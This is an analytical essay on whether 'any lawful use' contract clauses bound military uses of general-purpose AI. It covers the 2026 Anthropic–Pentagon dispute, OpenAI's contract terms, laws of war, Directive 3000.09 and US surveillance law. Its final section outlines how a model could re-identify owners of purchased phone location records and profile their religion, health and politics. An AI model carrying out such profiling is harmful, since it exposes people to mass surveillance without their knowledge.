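# Whether legality alone can bound military uses of general-purpose AI models

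## The question and the law behind it

The US military gets much of its artificial intelligence from commercial developers, whose contracts set out how it may be used. In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) began requiring its AI suppliers to accept a lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. The usual wording is "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes". In its plain form, the clause prevents the supplier from adding its own limits. How tightly it restricts the military depends on the law and the people who apply it.

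General-purpose models are AI models that people can use for many tasks their developers did not specify in advance. The main examples are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, and the models can then answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which US national security agencies were using Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an extreme use in which Claude would itself classify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions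 for an attack held, and launch the strike.

The legal scholar Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, divides military AI along this line. Decision-support systems inform a human decision, for example by proposing targets. Other systems make and execute decisions with no further human input. These include autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once activated. Buchan admits that the division is rather crude. It is cruder still for a general-purpose model, which can fall on either side depending on the software around it and the permissions its operators give it.

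Suppliers have tried to keep some control over how customers use their models through usage policies, which list uses that customers agree to avoid. These policies are contractual promises, separate from anything a developer builds into the product, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that by January 2026 the Pentagon policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

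### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the Pentagon did not treat the two prohibitions as a security problem. In July 2025 it contracted Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years and was worth up to $200 million.

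The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides started discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to accept a provision letting the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

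While the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic, it turned its demand on the company into a general rule. In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". By mid-February it was pressing all four developers to accept the same standard, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. An unnamed official told Axios that one of the other three had agreed and that the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic.

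Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", Hegseth said, but the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's account of what followed as undisputed. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a status that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. (Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats its product as essential to it.)

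On 26 February Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's request, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept it. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request "simple" and "common-sense" (Salcedo, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026). The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Courts have since disagreed about whether the penalties were lawful, and the litigation was still running in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

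OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In May 2026 the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* named eight companies that had agreed to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

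A lawful-use clause already rules out whatever the law prohibits, so Anthropic's two exceptions could matter only where the law permits something or where people disagree about what it permits. Amodei made this argument about surveillance. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a vast scale. In June 2026, the White House promised in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) never to use AI to "conduct unlawful surveillance against the American people". That promise does not cover buying these records, which is lawful.

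Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons had much less to do with law. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them.

The Pentagon's complaint was mostly about who decides. The official who spoke to Axios said the two forbidden categories had a considerable gray area, and the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block some of them. Hegseth was harsher, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two sides disagreed about whether the law alone should limit those decisions.

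### The rules on attack

In this dispute, "lawful" refers to two bodies of law. The surveillance of Americans is mainly a matter for the US Constitution and US statutes. The use of force in war falls under international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought and is also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Much of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them. Three of its rules matter most when a force plans an attack.

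The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. For example, an artillery crew may shell an ammunition depot but not the school across the road. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality deals with civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who expects an attack on one sniper to bring down an apartment block full of families may not launch it.

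The rule on precautions in attack applies before and during an operation. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm down, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If an artillery shell factory is empty at night and a night raid would work just as well, the attacker should attack at night.

None of these rules sets a fixed threshold. No number defines "excessive", and what is "feasible" depends on the time and information available. The law also judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known when they decided, rather than by how the attack turned out. A decision-support system affects what a commander knows, even if it never fires a weapon. When a commander relies on a model's output to verify a target, the reliability of that verification depends on the model's error rate,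 whether or not anyone has measured it.

Lawyers also distinguish between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a particular use of it is lawful. No use of a weapon is legal if a treaty bans it outright, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve gas, if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if it is of a nature to cause suffering that serves no military purpose. A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully. For example, a soldier who shoots a prisoner with a rifle commits a war crime, even though the rifle is a lawful weapon.

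Finding that a general-purpose model is lawful in itself would settle almost nothing about whether a particular use of it is lawful. No treaty bans language models, and a model that can rank targets also has plainly lawful uses, such as drafting supply requests. Legality therefore depends almost entirely on the particular use, and there may be thousands of uses, many of which neither party had in mind when they signed the contract.

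Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is the general way in which a force uses its weapons or means. As Buchan explains, the review should keep a weapon off the battlefield if its use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and the state should restrict its use if it would be prohibited only in some.

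More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both review new weapons, which the United States does as a matter of policy rather than legal duty. Both are still bound by the core rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, because these rules are also custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. The duty to review new weapons is less clearly part of custom, since the US government denies that Article 36 reflects it.

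### What legality needs in order to work as a limit

Suppose legality is the only limit a contract places on a military's use of a model. That limit will prevent dangerous uses only if three conditions are all met.

A lawful-use clause adds no prohibition of its own, so it prevents dangerous uses only if the law already forbids them. Amodei uses the example of purchased records to claim that the law already fails to do so for domestic surveillance. The answer is less obvious for autonomous weapons. Distinction and proportionality clearly apply to an attack that a machine carries out, but it is much less clear whether they forbid letting a machine choose the target, or how reliable the machine would have to be.

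Someone must judge soundly what the law forbids, and someone else must be able to check that judgement. A word like "excessive" leaves room for both honest mistakes and convenient readings, and few outsiders will see either when an operation is classified. The White House places responsibility with commanders, directors and agency heads, in a chain of command that runs up to the president. This arrangement could limit military uses if lawyers inside the chain can refuse approval without being overruled, or if a court or Congress can find out what happened. Without such a check, restricting a model to "lawful" uses would come close to allowing whatever the government's own lawyers approve.

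The check must also work for general-purpose models. States developed weapons reviews around arms such as rifles and missiles, which have a known purpose and which engineers can test on a range before anyone fields them. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and its supplier replaces it often. In the Department of War memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth directed officials to get the latest models to the force within 30 days of public release.

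## What a lawful-use clause says and how it is enforced

In a Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees Pentagon buying, until 8 July to carry out his order on "any lawful use" language. In the same passage, he told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy.

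The order reversed ordinary practice. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys commercial software, it normally starts from the vendor's standard terms, including any usage policy. The Pentagon signed its AI agreements of July 2025 as "other transactions", which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. The terms of such an agreement are whatever the two sides negotiate, including whether to restrict the Pentagon's use.

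### How far the order has gone

The Pentagon does not seem to have published its standard wording. A law firm's post on LexBlog, written after the January memorandum, described it as "not yet publicly released". On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers AI contract templates, but Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that these implement a different demand, President Trump's order that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Pentagon could still have given contracting officers a lawful-use clause without making it public.

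The individual deals are also mostly secret. The eight companies the Pentagon named in May agreed to "lawful operational use", but that phrase comes from a press release. Little is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. In early March, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that xAI had signed a contract for classified work. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* only that the newer deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

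The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, nearly extended the rule to civilian agencies through a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, GSA dropped both provisions in June and limited the licence to the work described in each contract.

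GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reviews the changes since June and mentions no return of the broad licence. The clause overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But a usage policy that forbids something outside the contracted work would not obviously conflict with the clause. Suppliers to civilian agencies therefore still seem able to keep limits that the Pentagon wants its own suppliers to give up.

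### Flat limits and conditional ones

Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were flat: they applied whether or not the law allowed the use.

According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, Emil Michael wanted a softer clause during the negotiations, in which the Pentagon would promise "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers regarded "as appropriate" as a loophole. If the Pentagon decided that an override was inappropriate, for instance because an enemy might hijack it, the clause would not require one.

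OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after it reached the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that sound as unconditional as Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language, however, is conditional. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" but may not use it to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

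The original text treated surveillance similarly, ruling out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The authorities include the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs spying inside the United States.

If a contract permits all lawful uses, a ban that applies only where the law already forbids a use adds no restriction. For example, a ban on autonomous attacks wherever the law requires human control rules out only attacks that were already unlawful. OpenAI's clause restricts the Pentagon slightly more because it also covers Pentagon policy, which a commander can break without breaking any law, but the Pentagon writes that policy itself.

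On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment that went beyond existing law. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

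The table below shows how three sets of terms apply to some sample uses, assuming that the attacks otherwise comply with international humanitarian law and that buying the location records is lawful, as Amodei says.

| Sample use | Plain lawful-use clause | OpenAI's clause, as amended | Anthropic's two prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating captured documents | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
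| Autonomous attack where the law requires human control | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Autonomous attack where only Pentagon policy requires human control | Unclear, since policy may not count as law | Barred | Barred |
| Autonomous attack where neither law nor policy requires human control | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Searching purchased location records of millions of Americans | Allowed | Barred, on an ordinary reading | Barred |

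OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms on weapons differ only over attacks that neither law nor policy forbids. OpenAI maintains that its models could not power weapons for such attacks anyway, because it supplies the models only through the cloud. This is a technical safeguard, and the published contract language does not commit OpenAI to it.

On purchased data, the amendment brings OpenAI's position much closer to Anthropic's, though several of its words are open to argument. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, tested it by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, in comments that thezvi reproduced. This lawyer would argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance, because the amendment cites FISA, which defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications. The words "tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest continuing activity, so they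 might not cover a single search for everyone who had a Samsung phone near a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March.

The argument from FISA looks weak, because the amendment expressly mentions "commercially acquired" information and this reading would give those words almost no effect. The argument about one-off searches is better, since the published text does not define tracking or monitoring. Carson still thought the amendment was an improvement if the Pentagon carries it out in good faith.

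Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, worried instead about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign network and the answer included detailed profiles of Americans who had contact with that network, the Pentagon could say it had never set out to watch those people. Whether it had broken its promise would then depend on how it described the task, though it would hold the same profiles either way.

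### What restating the law can add

A contractual promise to obey the law can still be useful because it can give the company a claim it would not otherwise have. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the Pentagon has promised OpenAI that it will respect those rights, the company can treat a violation as a breach of contract, as Tillipman pointed out in Washington Technology. The same applies to a promise to follow Pentagon policy, which officials might otherwise ignore without breaching any obligation to an outside company.

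OpenAI also claims that its contract holds the Pentagon's use of the models to the standards that applied at signing, even if the government later loosens its laws or policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This would be a real limit, since it would forbid some uses that had become lawful.

The published text only partly supports this claim. It cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, with the date 25 January 2023. Tillipman considers this a hint that the parties meant that version. OpenAI has not published the part of the contract that would show whether it adopts the directive as it stood on that date or as the Pentagon may amend it.

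The date also appears only in the sentence about testing, which requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon replaced the directive in 2027 with one that demanded less testing and dropped any requirement of human control, OpenAI could plausibly insist on the old testing standard. It would have a much harder time insisting on human control, because Pentagon policy would no longer require it, and the ban applies only where law, regulation, or policy requires human control.

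The surveillance terms seem no more likely to lock in current rules. They cite the "National Security Act of 1947" and the "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of ..." (the contract's name for FISA), but those years are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. The terms also refer to "applicable" Pentagon directives without giving a date. thezvi was very confident that the contract's surveillance paragraph does not lock in current rules, but could see a case that the reference to the dated directive does.

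The Pentagon might not have to rewrite the directive. In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute, which include Pentagon directives. If the board waived part of the directive for a particular system, the Pentagon could argue that its policy no longer required human control in that case. OpenAI could reply that a waiver does not change the policy, but the published text does not settle the point.

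### Who interprets the clause, and what the supplier sees

During an operation, the Pentagon decides what its contract allows. Tillipman describes the government as the first interpreter of a lawful-use clause and often the only one, because the supplier can challenge its reading only afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to accept this, having told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." According to thezvi, Altman has also said that OpenAI would refuse an unconstitutional use even if the Pentagon considered it legal. To do that, OpenAI would probably have to interpret the law for itself.

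A supplier has to know what the Pentagon is doing before it can challenge the Pentagon's reading. In her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technically or check directly. Once Anthropic hands over a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

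The court's account differs from thezvi's report in March that Anthropic's classifiers could refuse requests and its engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable because it rests on declarations that the government did not rebut.

The findings weaken Hegseth's charge that Anthropic sought a veto over military operations, because a company that can neither see nor stop a use cannot veto it in practice. The Pentagon had a more reasonable version of this complaint. In a declaration to the court, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander who wanted to honour the contract might still have had to call the company during a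 mission.

Anthropic could not see a use of Claude directly, but it could ask someone who could. Before the break, an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the use. Yet Michael counted this questioning against Anthropic in the memorandum that justified calling it a supply chain risk.

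The District Court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But the D.C. Circuit backed the Pentagon's removal of the company under a different statute. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes in public. A supplier that cannot see how its model is used in classified work may therefore hesitate to ask questions or to publicise the answers.

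OpenAI says its position is better. It runs its own safety software in a cloud-only deployment and has security-cleared staff working with the government, which it says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. It is less certain whether OpenAI may act on what it sees. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety software, while the Pentagon has a right to all lawful uses. If the software blocks a lawful use, the two provisions conflict, and as Tillipman notes, the published text does not show which prevails.

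### The "minimal refusal rates" record

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals take effect without anyone having to monitor use or go to court. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, September 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in P00003, a heavily redacted contract document that expands OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The Intercept obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

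OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this language. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

Some evidence suggests that the document with the refusal language was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate page, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the refusal language was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

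Biddle's reporting does not establish which version the two sides signed. The signature page could refer to a later text with the same label, which would fit OpenAI's account. But OpenAI also confirms that the Pentagon proposed the language. The proposal fits Hegseth's January demand for models "free from usage policy constraints", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Three weeks after the February signature, OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks and said that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". A model could keep some guardrails and still refuse very little, so this promise does not strictly conflict with the Pentagon's request.

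### What a supplier can do about a breach

A supplier that discovers a forbidden use under an ordinary federal contract would typically have to keep working while it pursued a claim, and if it won, it would usually get money. The statute that sets up this process does not cover "other transactions," such as the July 2025 agreements. Tillipman explains that a supplier under such an agreement has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind of contract it signed for classified work. When a model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude does through the data company Palantir, the developer's rights may depend on its contract with that company.

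OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. But termination would also end the permitted uses of the model, and it would come after the forbidden use had begun.

Withdrawing the model may not work at all if the military depends on it. In March, Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. When Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic on 27 February, he announced that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Amodei had already offered more than once to assist with a handover, so nobody tested the threat. A supplier that left in protest at a particular use could face the same demand, and might have to keep providing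 the model while that use continued.

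## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

The law permits a great deal in both of the areas that Anthropic tried to exclude, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

### Attacks that are unlawful with any weapon

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack whether a soldier, a missile or a language model picks the target. The ban on killing a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight applies in the same way. A commander who sends a drone swarm to shoot every man in a village commits a war crime, even if software chooses the individual victims.

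These rules restrict what an attacker may hit. They do not expressly require a person to choose the target, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The closest is the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone choosing the victim. The United States never joined that treaty.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on binding rules. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US government does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians.

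It is also hard to say what a ban should cover. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes missile interceptors that armed forces have used for decades, since these select and engage targets by themselves once activated. A UN expert group's 2026 wording adds that the weapon must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because an interceptor that targets only missiles can kill people when debris lands on a town.

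Congress has not banned autonomous weapons. The statutes that the Congressional Research Service lists require disclosure. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes its policy on these weapons, report every year until 2029 on the ones it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver. These requirements don't limit how many autonomous weapons it can field.

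### Directive 3000.09

The most specific US rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. It also does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

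Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level can differ between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment also does not require anyone at the controls. A commander who understands how a weapon behaves could exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target, and then let the weapon pick each target.

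The weapons ban in OpenAI's contract applies only where some rule "requires human control". The directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service expressly distinguishes from manual control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never triggers the ban.

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials may approve weapons that have no human in the loop. It contains no rule that a human must always be in the loop for critical operational decisions. Yet a Pentagon official cited the directive in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which described Pentagon policy as "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". OpenAI could answer with that statement, but the directive does not support it.

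Most autonomous weapons need that approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon, that it has been tested in realistic conditions, and that its legal review is complete.

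The weapon must also keep its attacks within a set time and area, and stop or ask an operator for input if it cannot. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concluded in *NOTEWORTHY* that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. For example, a supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles is exempt if it targets objects rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, because an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets. A missile is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a formation of tanks that an operator picked out, but autonomous if the operator sends it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model.

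The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on what the military intends. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could act fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use.

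The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the reviewing officials had to request the waiver together. Scharre observed that the 2023 text replaced an "and" with an "or", so any one of them can now request it. Even with a waiver, the weapon must meet the general standard of human judgment and undergo the legal review required by separate Pentagon rules, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that it meets either requirement.

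Much of what a general-purpose model does for a military falls outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system. A stand-alone model that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets would probably fall outside it too, even if officers struck every target it proposed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

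Where the directive does apply, one of its rules is awkward to apply to general-purpose models. It requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which call for AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. A contract for "any lawful use" defines no uses, so the military would have to define them for each weapon.

### Whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026

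On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, responded a week later with a letter asking Secretary Hegseth more than half a dozen questions (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). He worried that a rushed rewrite might shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to put reliability first.

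It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In late July Tan described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. A draft by Lundgren and Wood, dated 3 November, still gives the 2023 definition as the Pentagon's, but this is weak evidence that the definition is unchanged, because they had last checked at least one of their web sources in July. The Pentagon must tell Congress about a change but does not have to tell the public, so outsiders may not know what "Department policy" now means in a contract like OpenAI's.

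A Senate bill would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the bill's final passage as uncertain.

### The law on surveillance

Several laws restrict how the government may spy on Americans. The most general is the Fourth Amendment, which usually requires a warrant for a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally have no constitutional privacy in information they hand to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location history from a phone company. But that case concerned records the government had compelled a company to produce, and the Court did not decide whether the government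 needs a warrant for records it can buy.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The Act defines electronic surveillance, roughly, as intercepting communications or monitoring people with a device. Buying data from a broker does not obviously count as either. The Stored Communications Act bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a court order, but a broker that gets its data from weather apps is usually not such a company.

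Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not cover, especially abroad. Agencies do not need a court's approval for each operation under the order, and a president can amend it. They mostly target foreigners, but they also collect Americans' messages, which often pass through other countries or are stored there. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two advocacy groups backing Anthropic in court, cites a 2013 news report that the National Security Agency was collecting nearly five billion phone location records a day, some of them Americans'.

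The order requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they handle information about Americans. The Pentagon's procedures treat information as "publicly available" if the public can buy it, which makes it easier for military intelligence to collect.

Pentagon agencies have used this freedom for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that for two and a half years it had been buying location data from smartphones in the United States. It kept the American data in a separate database, which staff could search with approval from agency officials rather than a judge. It did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant. According to the ACLU and CDT, US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked devices inside it, and trace where else a device has been. Other parts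 of the Pentagon bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

NSPM-11 does not seem to change this, since the ban that the law firm Crowell & Moring quotes from it covers only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

### From location records to profiles

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a month of location records for ten million American phones. Each row contains a device number, a place and a time, but no name. From one row, the agency might learn that a phone was at a petrol station in Ohio at 8.10 on a Tuesday morning, but almost nothing about the phone's owner.

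The agency then asks a model to work out who owns each phone. The model writes software that finds where each phone is on most nights and most working days, usually the owner's home and workplace. It compares the home address with property records and the workplace with online CVs until only one name fits. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court noted that a few points of someone's location history are almost always enough to identify them.

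Next, the model adds the owner's public posts and purchased browsing records. It then writes a short profile stating that the owner attends a mosque on Fridays, has visited a cancer clinic twice, went to a protest on the 14th and has been reading about divorce. The model repeats this process for the next phone.

Ordinary software could already sort coordinates. A language model can also read posts, CVs and web histories in different formats, which used to take a person. An analyst who spent two hours on each profile would need 20 million hours, or about 10,000 working years, to get through the whole file. The labor required kept most people from being profiled this way, even where the law did not protect them.

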